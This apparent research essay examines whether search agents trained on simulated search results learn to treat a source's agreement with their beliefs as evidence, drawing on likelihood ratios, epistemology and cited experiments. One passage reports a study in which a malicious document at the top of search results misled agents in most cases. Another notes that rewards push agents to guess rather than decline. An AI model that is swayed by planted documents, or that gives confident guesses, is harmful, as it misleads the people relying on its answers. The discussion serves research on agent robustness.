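Models may share mistakes because they learn the same associations from similar text. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a model that was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model named the Association for Computing Machinery, which is much more strongly associated with the phrase "computer scientist" than the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A second model trained on similar text could easily make the same guess.

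Even so, models do not always converge. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 percent across the questions.

Some measures also exaggerate the overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where an error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither would hold a false belief.

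The multiple-choice results may not carry over to documents either, because a simulator writes free text and isn't limited to a few wrong options. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), one model gave three different wrong dates when asked the same question three times. The two dates for *The Angel of Darkness* are similar. Arbitrary facts such as dates have many possible wrong values, often with none clearly more likely than the others, so a simulator may contradict an agent on them quite often even if both are guessing. Shared mistakes are more likely when a question has one tempting wrong answer, as the Adve question does.

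### Firm beliefs and weak ones

Self-search, the method of Fan and colleagues, is the extreme case of similarity. If we treat the agent's most probable answer, with probability $p$, as its belief, then a document whose answer is drawn from the agent's own probability distribution contradicts that belief with probability $1 - p$. If the agent answers "Genoa" 40 percent of the time, 60 percent of such documents will contain a different answer, but only 5 percent will if it answers "Genoa" 95 percent of the time. In practice, the agent writes the documents after its reasoning, in the same pass, which probably raises agreement further.

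Self-search thus rarely contradicts the agent's firm beliefs, though it often contradicts weak ones. The same may be true, to a lesser extent, of a separate simulator from the same family, if the two models tend to be confident about the same things. The closed-loop worry is mainly about false beliefs that the agent holds firmly. A contradiction rate that counted every guess as a belief could be high even if the simulated documents almost never contradicted those false beliefs.

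Real documents can also have a low contradiction rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that Wikipedia overlaps with pretraining text, so many pages in a fixed Wikipedia corpus will agree with what an agent already believes. But an agent that misremembers a stored page can still correct its mistake by retrieving the page.

### What noisy documents leave out

Noisy documents are meant to make the task harder, but they do not necessarily contradict the agent. Sun and colleagues describe them in their introduction as documents that lead to incorrect answers, but they label documents only by whether they contain enough information to answer the query. A web page that confidently gave a wrong answer might even be labeled useful, because it would seem to answer the query.

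None of the ten noisy samples contains an alternative to the correct answer. The Tour de France samples mention prize money, time gaps and Joop Zoetemelk's second place in another year. The false claims about a Swiss rider and "John Corrigan" could contradict something an agent knows, but they don't answer the question. An agent that believed Chris Froome came second in 2018 would find no reason in the noisy results to change its answer.

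If these samples are typical, noisy results lower the contradiction rate for final answers. An agent learns from them that search results can be useless, but it gets little practice with relevant, confident results that contradict its belief.

### Contradictions that the answer key forces

The strongest evidence against the premise that simulated documents seldom contradict the agent is that the simulator takes the correct answer from its prompt. When the agent is wrong about the final answer, a useful document that states the right one contradicts the agent, however similar the simulator and the agent are.

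This should happen often in ZeroSearch. Sun and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen agent to answer without search. It gave the exact reference answer to 27.6 percent of the test questions from Natural Questions and 21.0 percent of those from HotpotQA, the two collections that supply the training questions. Its answer therefore differed from the reference answer for 72 to 79 percent of questions.

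These figures allow a rough estimate of the contradiction rate for final answers. Assume that useful results always state the key, that noisy results never state any answer, and that the agent's beliefs about the training questions are about as accurate as in this test. With $p(t)$ again for the probability of noisy results and $a$ for the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, the rate is

$$C(t) = \big(1 - p(t)\big)(1 - a)$$

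Under the noise schedule for the seven-billion-parameter agents, the rate falls from 72–79 percent at the start of the run to 18–20 percent at the end, and averages 51–56 percent overall.

These estimates are probably too high. Exact matching counts a correct answer in different words as wrong, and some of the agent's wrong answers are low-confidence guesses. Useful results also don't always state the reference answer. In a two-hop question, for example, the first search may return only the intermediate fact. But even half the estimated rate would mean that simulated documents contradict the agent in about a quarter of searches. The claim that they rarely do is therefore hard to defend for final answers in ZeroSearch, at least early in training.

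The premise is more plausible for intermediate facts and other details, which the simulator has to supply from its own beliefs, and these partly overlap with the agent's. It is also more plausible for self-search and for simulators that never see the answer key. When the key forces a document to contradict the agent, the document is right as long as the key is, so the agent gets some practice replacing a false belief with a true one.

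### How to measure the contradiction rate

No published study appears to have measured how often simulated search results contradict the agent. The closest method is in *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), which examines how agents handle conflicts between their beliefs and other evidence. In one set of tests, a model answers each question without any documents, once as an open question and once as multiple choice. To separate beliefs from guesses, the paper keeps only the questions on which the two answers agree, then gives the model evidence that conflicts with its belief. For tasks in which conflicts arise naturally, it selects cases where the model is confident and wrong. Because the paper creates or selects these conflicts, its results cannot show how common they are in training.

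With a few changes, the same method could measure how often simulated documents contradict the agent. A researcher would record the agent's query at each search and ask the agent the underlying question more than once before it sees any results, to check whether its answer stays the same. A judge would then mark each simulated document as agreeing with that answer, contradicting it or leaving it open. The judge should only compare the two statements, since a model asked which one is true might share their mistakes. The researcher would need separate rates for final answers and intermediate facts, and for firm and weak beliefs. Sending the same queries to a real search engine would provide a baseline.

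Real search results probably contain a good deal of contradiction. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites Yuan and colleagues' finding that 57 percent of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other. This figure measures disagreement between documents, but an agent with a definite view on a disputed point must disagree with at least one of two incompatible paragraphs. If agents had definite views on all the disputed points, the results would contradict them on at least 57 percent of those queries. The rate would be lower where they had no definite view.

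Simulated results may contain less disagreement of this kind. *DeepStress* (2026), which tests search agents on generated documents of varying reliability, cautions that such documents may be cleaner and less diverse than real search results. Its simulator returns only one document per search, so documents from the same search can't conflict. ZeroSearch's simulator writes five at once, and these can disagree, as the two dates for *The Angel of Darkness* show. How often they disagree on a point that matters to the question is unknown.

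## When agreement between a source and a belief is evidence

How often documents contradict an agent matters because a source's agreement with a claim is evidence only if the source could have disagreed. The more likely a source is to give a different answer when the claim is false, the more its agreement supports the claim.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose an agent has already settled on an answer. Let $T$ mean that this answer is true, and $S$ that a source gives the same answer. Bayes' rule then says how far the agreement should move the odds:

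$$\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(\neg T \mid S)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)} \times \frac{P(S \mid T)}{P(S \mid \neg T)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability that the source gives the agent's answer when the agent is right, divided by the probability that it does so when the agent is wrong. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose the agent believes that Vincent Novello was born in London. A biographical dictionary whose editors checked the parish registers would probably print London if he was born there and hardly ever if he wasn't, so its likelihood ratio is high. A simulator that learned the same associations as the agent would write London wherever he was born, so its ratio is close to 1.

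A source is independent of the agent if their errors have different causes. In the simplest model, once the true answer is fixed, knowing the agent's answer does not help predict the source's. Independence is different from accuracy. Random guesses are independent of the agent's answers but useless as evidence, and a source that shares some of the agent's mistakes can still be worth reading if it contains information the agent lacks.

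### A worked example

In an illustrative case, an agent is right on 60 percent of questions and a source on 70 percent. If their errors are independent, both are right on 42 percent of questions (0.6 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 12 percent (0.4 × 0.3). If they give the same wrong answer in a tenth of those joint errors, or 1.2 percent of all questions, they agree on 43.2 percent of questions, and the shared answer is right in 97 percent of those cases (42/43.2).

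If the agent and the source have the same accuracies but share errors, they might both be right on 55 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 15 percent. They would then agree more often, on 70 percent of questions, but their shared answer would be right only 79 percent of the time. If the source is the agent itself and always repeats its answer, the two always agree, and the answer is right 60 percent of the time, as it was before.

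| Source | Both right | Same wrong answer | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Agent right when they agree | Agent right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 42% | 1.2% | 23 | 97% | 32% |
| Shared errors | 55% | 15% | 2.4 | 79% | 17% |
| The agent itself | 60% | 40% | 1 | 60% | They never disagree |

In the shared-error case, the source and the belief are both wrong on 25 percent of questions, and they are wrong in the same way on 60 percent of those. The 60 percent figure is the average rate that Kim and colleagues measured on one multiple-choice leaderboard.

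The last column shows that disagreement from a source that usually repeats the agent's mistakes should lower the agent's confidence more than disagreement from an independent source. Either kind of source is right in about half of its disagreements with the agent, much more often than the agent is.

A simulator with the answer key in its prompt fits none of these rows. If the key is correct, a useful document that states it never repeats the agent's mistake about the final answer, so agreement on that answer is excellent evidence. On intermediate facts, agreement with the same document may be no better evidence than agreement with the shared-error source.

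### Several copies of one newspaper

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein considers someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks the remembered time by picturing a page of the timetable. The picture is another memory, and it cannot confirm the first unless it can itself be tested. Wittgenstein compares this to a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its reports are true. The comparison rests on the principle, included in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, that justification means appealing to something independent.

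A second copy of the newspaper has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the truth of the headline, because the press prints the same words whether or not the story is true. The second copy can still show, for example, whether the first had a misprint. Self-search is closer to the imagined timetable, because the same weights produce both the belief and the document meant to check it.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested language models on a version of the newspaper case. They wrote claims about invented people, so the models could have no prior knowledge of them, and attributed the reports to invented news outlets. Each model read the reports and judged whether the claim was true. A Llama model with three billion parameters accepted 6 percent of the 80 false claims after one report, and 71 percent after three identical reports under different outlets'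 names. Acceptance rose from 21 to 90 percent for Microsoft's phi4, which has 14 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93 percent after one report.

A note stating that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to the two smaller models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims with it. Without the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 percent of the false claims after three identical reports and all of them after three differently worded ones. Simulated search results also vary in wording, so an agent that discounts only verbatim copies would still count one simulator's five snippets as five sources.

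Adding more copies can weaken the effect. Ten copies persuaded the Llama model of 44 percent of the false claims and phi4 of 50 percent, in both cases a smaller share than with three copies. On familiar subjects, the models' priors had more influence than the reports. Phi4 accepted 7 percent of false versions of known facts without any report and 24 percent after three copies. Both smaller models came out in 2024, before ZeroSearch, so models can treat copies as confirmation without being trained on ZeroSearch's simulated results.

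### Tracing documents to their origins

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) defines independence in a way that a program can apply. Two pieces of evidence are independent only if both trace back to acceptable original sources and they have none of those sources in common. All the snippets from one simulator fail this test, however different their styles and supposed publishers.

Passing the test does not guarantee statistical independence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that two documents with separate recorded origins can still depend on an unrecorded common source. For example, a Qwen simulator and a Llama agent could both have learned the same mistake from the web.

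Even when the origins are visible, many models make little use of them. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests models on 100 scenarios about fictional subjects, each with five pages that all depend on one weak source. In one, every page dates the founding of a place called Veramoor to 1204, but the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Seven of twelve models presented such claims as established in 29 to 96 percent of scenarios. The other five did so in at most 5 percent. These five also accepted 79 to 100 percent of matched claims backed by at least two independent primary records, so they were not simply refusing to commit themselves.

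Jiao and colleagues then gave every page the same neutral style and changed only the citation links. Now only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus treated one shared origin very differently from two independent ones. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, which had done well before, accepted most of the claims with a shared origin. They had apparently been reacting to the weak wording of the original post rather than to every page's dependence on it.

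Recognizing a shared origin and taking it into account are also separate abilities. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sourcing, it judged 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 final answers described the claim as established. Adding GPT-4o's verdict on the sourcing to the summary reduced that number to 3.

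*Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in agents that do their own research. According to *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026), these agents treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. Zhou and colleagues reduced the effect with a filter that merges pages with the same underlying structure into a single source. *EchoSpec* notes that the filter depends on the copies sharing a template, and reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning are also swayed by copies that don't share one.

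### Asking the same model many times

As more samples are drawn from one model, their majority vote settles on the model's most probable answer. Accuracy can then rise no further than the share of questions on which that answer is correct. By contrast, if 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

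Fan and colleagues found small gains from voting, averaged over six question sets, which fits this pattern. The chance that at least one sample was correct kept rising with more samples. On one set, Bamboogle, it reached 87.2 percent with 1,024 samples from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, two and a half times the figure for one sample. Recurring wrong answers may explain why voting improved less, but Fan and colleagues did not measure how often these occurred.

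In the worked example, the agent always repeated itself, but a model that samples its answers can disagree with itself, so agreement between its samples carries some information. It carries less when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly 90 percent of the time and the other half correctly 30 percent of the time, so its overall accuracy is again 60 percent. Each of the easier questions has only one possible wrong answer. Two samples that agree are right 92 percent of the time if the errors on the hard questions are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, but only 64 percent of the time if those errors all fall on one wrong answer.

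Agreement between a model's samples measures how confident the model is, which is a useful guide to accuracy when its mistakes vary from sample to sample. Agreement gives almost no warning of a false belief that the model holds firmly. No number of further samples would correct such a belief, but a single independent document might.

### When a model predicts its own observations

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tests more directly whether a model gains anything from text it wrote itself. The study used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks by finding, cleaning, heating and moving objects. It collected 1,590 decision points with four possible actions each and used a planning program to determine which action was best. A model rated every action after reading a short note on its outcome. Depending on the condition, the note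 gave the model's own prediction, another model's prediction or the true outcome.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices without notes, and the change in percentage points with each kind of note.

| Note | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 27 billion | Gemma, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| True outcome | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| The model's own prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
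| Qwen's prediction | +5.0 | (its own) | −1.0 |
| Llama's prediction | (its own) | −3.3 | −2.5 |

The models did use the notes, since accuracy fell by about 11 points when Chen and Chen attached true outcomes to the wrong actions. The models' own predictions didn't help because they were either wrong or redundant. Choices most often depended on whether an action was possible, and Llama predicted success for 86 percent of the impossible actions. Qwen and Gemma predicted failure much more reliably, but mostly for actions they already rated lowest without a note.

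True outcomes helped most where the model could not have known the answer. At 572 of the decision points, the best action was to look somewhere the agent had not yet seen. In those cases, the true outcome raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own predictions changed it by −3.0 to +2.1 points.

Qwen's predictions helped Llama because they contained information about the game that Llama lacked. But a second model does not always add useful information. The same predictions did not help Gemma, which was already as accurate as Qwen about what was possible, and Llama's optimistic predictions made both larger models worse. By analogy, a large simulator could give a small agent much useful information but add little for an agent of its own size.

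Over whole games, however, Qwen completed 81.3 percent of 134 games without notes and 90.3 percent with its own predictions, about as many as with true outcomes (88.8 percent). Yet about two thirds of the target objects it expected to find and went to look for were not there. Chen and Chen therefore tried a note that predicted nothing and only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place. That note raised the success rate to 87.3 percent, a gain of 6.0 points, compared with 9.0 points for the predictions.

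Their explanation is that a long game leaves the agent with more information than it uses, and a note written when it chooses brings the relevant part back. With its own predictions, Qwen returned less often to places it had already searched. Gemma gained 6.0 points from its own predictions but only 1.5 from the reminders, and the smaller gain was not significant, so the explanation is better supported for Qwen.

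This is consistent with the likelihood ratio, which assumes that the reasoner has already taken account of everything it knows. Language models have not done so, which may also be why self-search helps. But an agent could mistake a useful reminder for outside confirmation and become more confident than its knowledge justifies. Chen and Chen's models did not search the web or learn from the notes, so their study cannot show whether training would produce this mistake.

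### Learning which sources to trust

Agreement can also mislead an agent about a source's reliability. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel raised this problem in 2000 with the example of Roxanne, a driver who has no evidence that her gas gauge works. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the reading matches the tank's contents. In Titelbaum's version, she repeats this many times, infers that the reading always matches the contents, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

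This procedure, known as bootstrapping, is plainly worthless, but process reliabilism, a prominent theory of justification, seems to allow it. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* defines process reliabilism as the view that a belief is justified if it results from a highly reliable process and the believer has no reason to doubt it. If the gauge works, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank and her observations of the dial both meet this condition. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that a similar problem affects any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable.

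Roxanne takes her belief about the tank from the gauge, so the two match with probability 1 whether the gauge works or is broken. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even a thousand matches do not change the odds that the gauge works.

Defenders of reliabilism reply that if people had to establish that a source was reliable before learning anything from it, they would need a second source, and then a third to check the second. James van Cleve's 2003 essay on this dilemma, cited in Brueckner and Buford's *Bootstrapping and knowledge of reliability*, presents externalism in its title as "the only alternative to skepticism". Externalism is the view that a source's actual reliability can justify a belief even if the believer cannot establish that the source is reliable. Other defenders deny that reliabilism permits bootstrapping, because a procedure that certifies every gauge, working or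 broken, is not a reliable way to find out which gauges work. Kallestrup (2012) argues in *Bootstrap and rollback* that attempts to accept knowledge gained by bootstrapping fail.

The reply is a persuasive defense of initial trust, since a search agent could not learn anything from the web if it had to verify every site first. But a guaranteed match is still not evidence. An agent can reasonably believe a document without checking its publisher, and still be wrong to trust that publisher more because the document repeats what the agent already thought.

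Agreement can legitimately raise trust in a source when the two are independent. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann worked this out in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), using a model in which a witness is reliable with probability $\rho$. A reliable witness always reports the truth. An unreliable one asserts the claim with probability $a$, whether or not it is true. If the listener gave the claim a probability of $h$ beforehand, then after the report the probability that the witness is reliable is

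$$\rho' = \frac{\rho h}{\rho h + (1 - \rho)\,a}$$

This is higher than $\rho$ whenever $h$ is greater than $a$, so plausible reports raise trust in the witness and sufficiently surprising ones lower it. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.2. If the listener already considered the claim 80 percent likely, trust in the witness rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the listener considered it 5 percent likely, trust falls to 20 percent.

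Some suspicion of a surprising source is therefore rational, but the report should still make the listener more confident in the claim. The report's likelihood ratio is $1 + \rho / \big((1 - \rho)a\big)$, which is 6 with these numbers, so the claim's probability rises from 5 to 24 percent even as trust in the witness falls. If a second, independent witness with the same characteristics reports the same thing, the claim's probability rises to 65 percent and trust in the first witness recovers to 55 percent. If the second report is a copy of the first, both figures stay where they were after the first report. An agent that rejects a surprising document outright, or never looks for a second source, would miss most of what it could learn from the evidence.

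An agent using the formula could also repeat Roxanne's mistake while appearing to reason carefully. Suppose the agent is 80 percent confident of an answer, and a simulator with the same beliefs writes a document that gives that answer. The formula would raise the agent's trust in the source to 80 percent, even though the document would have given the same answer whether or not it was true. The calculation is sound only if the source's report does not depend on whatever caused the agent's belief.

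Roxanne could avoid the circularity by measuring the fuel with a dipstick. During training, the answer key can serve as a similar check, because it shows whether an answer the agent and the document agreed on was correct. Training with an outcome reward provides no such check for intermediate facts.

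## What the reward teaches an agent about agreement

The third step of the closed-loop argument is that the agent learns through training to use agreement as a cue. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so training will systematically strengthen this habit only if it leads to more correct answers than the alternatives do.

### Following documents or keeping beliefs

A simple model, offered as an illustration and not a result from the literature, helps to separate the incentives. For each training question, the agent has an initial belief that is right with probability $a$, and the search results give one answer that is right with probability $s$. The accuracy of always adopting the search results' answer is therefore $s - a$ higher than that of always keeping the initial belief.

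This holds however correlated the errors are. If $J$ is the share of questions on which both are right, then only the document is right on $s - J$ of the questions, and only the belief is right on $a - J$. The difference is

$$(s - J) - (a - J) = s - a$$

More shared errors raise $J$, but $J$ cancels, so a closed loop does not by itself teach an agent to stick to its own answers. If the simulator is right more often than the agent, following the simulator's documents raises the reward even when the simulator repeats most of the agent's mistakes.

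A closed loop removes many of the disagreements from which an agent could learn when to trust the document and when to trust its own belief. An agent with perfect judgment would be right whenever either one was right. When documents are at least as accurate as beliefs, this agent would score $a - J$ higher than one that always follows documents. The table applies this to the earlier worked example, in which the agent is right on 60 percent of questions and the source is right on 70 percent, or on 60 percent if the source is the agent itself.

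| Source | Only the document is right | Only the belief is right | Gain from always following documents | Further gain from perfect judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 28% | 18% | 10 points | 18 points |
| Shared errors | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 5 points |
| The agent itself | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |

Shared errors cut the gain from good judgment by more than two thirds but do not change the gain from following documents. When the document and the belief agree, both rules produce the same answer and reward, so an agent cannot learn from those questions which rule to prefer.

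### Why Search-R1 searches on every question

Published scores suggest that $s$ is well above $a$ on the usual question sets. Sun and colleagues trained one seven-billion-parameter Qwen agent to answer from memory and another with simulated search. The first averaged 27.2 percent on seven question sets, and the second averaged 40.9 percent using Google. These scores measure agents, not documents, so the gap of about 14 points is only a rough guide to $s - a$.

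With a gap like this and no penalty for searching, we would expect an agent to search every time. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the released seven-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent searched on every test question, although it could have answered 27.6 percent of them correctly from memory. Search-R1 was trained on real Wikipedia passages, so simulated results did not cause this habit.

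Penalizing searches makes an agent search less but does not teach it which searches it can skip. In one comparison, Lin and colleagues reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.05 for each search. A Qwen agent with three billion parameters trained this way skipped many searches, but it had the right answer in memory in only 36 percent of those cases. Its average accuracy was 33.2 percent, compared with 38.1 percent for an agent trained without the penalty.

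AdaSearch instead trains two skills separately. The agent first practices answering both with and without search. It then learns to judge whether its memory is enough, using its own success rate on each training question as the standard. The resulting agent made roughly a third fewer searches than Search-R1 and reached 36.0 percent accuracy. When it skipped a search, its memory was right 45 percent of the time. Agents can thus learn something about the limits of their knowledge, but here they learned it when rewarded for judging whether their memory was enough, not when rewarded for final answers alone.

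### The answer key makes agreement look infallible

When a useful document in ZeroSearch states the answer key, an agent that agrees with it on the final answer always gets a full reward, apart from errors in the key. In the worked example, an answer that agrees with a source is right 97 percent of the time if errors are independent and 79 percent if they are shared. An agent that had learned to treat agreement as proof would be too confident in both cases, and much more so when errors are shared.

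However, the same documents are also right when they disagree with the agent. An agent that copies the document earns the full reward either way, without having to compare the document with its beliefs. In this situation, agreement always indicates that the document is right, but using that cue adds nothing to the reward.

It could add something when the results leave a choice open. Suppose one snippet gives the key, another gives a wrong answer, and nothing else distinguishes them. The agent picks whichever matches its belief. The key matches with probability $a$. The wrong answer matches with probability $(1 - a)q$, where $q$ is the chance that a mistaken agent has made the same mistake as the snippet. Agreement therefore points to the right snippet more often than to the wrong one if

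$$q < \frac{a}{1 - a}$$

A seven-billion-parameter model is right on roughly a quarter of ZeroSearch's training questions. For an agent at that level, the limit on $q$ is one third. The matching snippet is right 77 percent of the time if $q$ is 0.1, but only 36 percent of the time if $q$ is 0.6, which is worse than tossing a coin. Shared mistakes that frequent would make agreement lower the agent's reward, so training would discourage it. For an agent that is right on 60 percent of its questions, agreement favors the right snippet even if all its mistakes match. The third premise is therefore most plausible for agents that already know most of the answers.

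With a real search engine, the reward partly checks intermediate facts. An agent that misidentified Clara Novello's father as another musician would usually find a different birthplace, or none, and lose the reward. A simulator with the answer key can remove this check by supplying the expected birthplace even for the wrong musician. Checking the name against other evidence would then not improve the agent's score.

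### A second search of the same simulator

An agent in a closed loop also loses little accuracy by stopping at the first agreement. Suppose errors are shared as in the worked example, so that an answer on which the agent and the first document agree is right 79 percent of the time. If the agent searches again and the simulator repeats the same answer, accuracy stays at 79 percent. If the second document were instead an independent page with 90 percent accuracy on these questions, an agent that followed it would gain 11 percentage points by searching again.

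Experiments on self-search offer some evidence that consulting the same weights again adds little. Fan and colleagues had models not yet trained to search write queries and answer them from memory for up to ten rounds. In another test, they added "Wait, wait, wait" after each response to make the model reconsider. They measured how often at least one of several attempts was correct, and neither method did better than sampling new answers with the same number of tokens.

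The absence of a penalty for stopping early does not give an agent an incentive to do so, however. If one rollout stops after the first search, another searches again, and both end with the right answer, they receive the same reward. The reward then does not directly favor either, although limits on length and the risk of formatting errors may favor the shorter one. The published training curves also show no steady drift toward stopping early. In ZeroSearch, the number of rounds that a three-billion-parameter Llama agent used fell at first, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the agent dropping redundant searches. It then rose sharply and leveled off.

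Clean collections of real documents may create the same weakness. Yang and colleagues argue that Search-R1's reward favors answering from the first passage that states an answer, because nothing in its training makes further searching worthwhile. If they are right, agents learn to stop early because their training documents are too reliable to need checking, and a simulator with the answer key can produce such documents too.

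### What an agent learns from noise

Noisy documents interrupt this pattern. For seven-billion-parameter agents in ZeroSearch, the probability of noisy results rises to 75 percent by the end of training. If useful results always state the answer in the answer key and noisy results never give an answer, an agent that relied only on documents would then be right 25 percent of the time, about as often as one answering from memory alone.

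An agent does not have to choose one source for all questions. It can use an answer when the results contain one, and otherwise search again or guess from memory. Suppose each search has its own 75 percent chance of returning noise, the question needs only one fact, and the agent's memory is right 25 percent of the time. After $n$ searches, the agent's chance of a correct answer is

$$1 - 0.75^{n} + 0.75^{n} \times 0.25$$

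This is 25 percent with no search, 44 percent with one, 58 percent with two and 68 percent with three. Another search is always better than an immediate guess, so the noise mainly encourages the agent to keep searching. Memory becomes useful when the agent reaches its limit on actions.

At that point, any guess that might be right earns more reward on average than admitting ignorance, because an exact-match reward gives zero to both wrong answers and refusals. Yang and colleagues show that if a wrong answer instead scores $-\lambda$, a refusal zero and a correct answer 1, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the probability of being right exceeds $\lambda / (1 + \lambda)$. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50 percent. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model without a penalty, using the Search-R1 recipe, and tested it on questions whose supporting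 evidence they had deleted. The model declined to answer 47 percent of these questions before training. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3 and 14 percent across three runs.

In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested how the quality of the search engine affects what agents learn. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of four engines. With one that returned random Wikipedia passages, the agent quickly stopped searching and ended with an average accuracy of 24.1 percent. With BM25, an older keyword-matching method, it gradually searched more often and reached 35.2 percent. With the best engine, it searched a moderate number of times and reached 43.0 percent.

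ZeroSearch with noise resembles a weak search engine more than a random one, because even at the end of training a quarter of its results are useful. Its agents should therefore learn to search more rather than give up. If noisy results offer no rival answer, as in the published samples, an agent that answers from memory is supplying missing information, not overruling a document. An agent might also come to trust its memory over documents that contradict it, but the reward does not directly encourage that.

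Sun and colleagues also tried a constant 50 percent chance of noise. A three-billion-parameter Qwen agent then averaged 32.6 percent with Google, compared with 34.5 percent under the usual schedule, which rises from 0 to 25 percent. They attribute the difference to the gradual increase in difficulty, but the usual schedule produces noise in only about 10 percent of results overall, so the smaller amount of noise could also explain it.

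### Three predictions about trained agents

These incentives pull in different directions. They support three predictions about what an agent will do when a real source contradicts it.

The agent may rely too much on its prior. In support, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Goyal and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on many examples whose answers are already stored in its parameters makes it rely more on its parametric beliefs and less on the text it is given. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) explains that a model that learned the answer in pretraining does not need the text to produce it.

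Both works concern supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, so their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning. Their reasoning also suggests the opposite effect for ZeroSearch. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* recommends training on examples in which the model's belief is wrong, because these teach it to rely on the supplied text. ZeroSearch's agents hold wrong beliefs about most of their training questions, and useful documents correct them. The earlier prediction is stronger for self-search, where the documents come from the agent's own beliefs.

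The agent may also trust documents too much. This follows from the model if $s$ is much larger than $a$, especially if documents with the answer key are never wrong about it. Lin and colleagues placed a malicious document at the top of the first search's results. The document misled a three-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent in 91.7 percent of cases and an AdaSearch agent in 76.7 percent.

The improvement appears to come almost entirely from searching less. Search-R1 searched in 97 percent of these cases and AdaSearch in 80 percent. If the attack works only when the agent searches, it succeeded in about 95 percent of the cases where Search-R1 searched and 96 percent of those where AdaSearch did. Learning when to search did not make the agent more critical of what it found. However, the test did not establish what the agents believed beforehand, so it measures how easily documents mislead them,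 not how they respond when a document contradicts a firm belief.

Finally, training may produce no settled habit. In self-search, $s$ is close to $a$, so neither rule has an advantage. When documents almost never contradict a firm belief, the agent can learn little from the reward about how to handle such a contradiction. It would then keep the original model's tendency or acquire a new one by accident, and two training runs of the same design could end differently.

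A test with both true and false documents could distinguish between these predictions. An agent that trusts its prior too much would reject both kinds when they contradict it, and one that trusts documents too much would accept both. If the agent has no settled habit, the results would vary between questions or training runs. Accuracy on ordinary question sets cannot show the difference, because most of the real documents in them are helpful.

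### An experiment with known beliefs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how an outcome reward changes the balance between a prior and new evidence. To know the prior exactly, they trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the way and the agent has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80 percent of the time, but in some puzzles the lock has changed and only the hammer works. A single failure of the key could be bad luck, but several suggest that the lock has changed.

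In one condition, the lock changes in 5 percent of puzzles. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has changed is 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. If the next attempt is the last, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes about 44 percent. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22 percent of the time after one failure and 56 percent after two, within one percentage point of the probabilities that the lock had changed.

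After reinforcement learning, these figures were 10 and 77 percent. The models stuck with the key more often when it was the better choice and abandoned it more often when it was not. The outcome reward thus did not teach them to stick with the key regardless, even though the key worked in most puzzles. It did make their choices more extreme than the evidence justified, because the reward depends on choosing the better option, not on holding accurate degrees of belief. Similarly, a search agent may learn to follow documents almost always if that is usually the better choice.

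The result changed when the models had few examples of the switch to the hammer before reinforcement learning. When the switch appeared in at most one of every 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it. Reinforcement learning instead reduced the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

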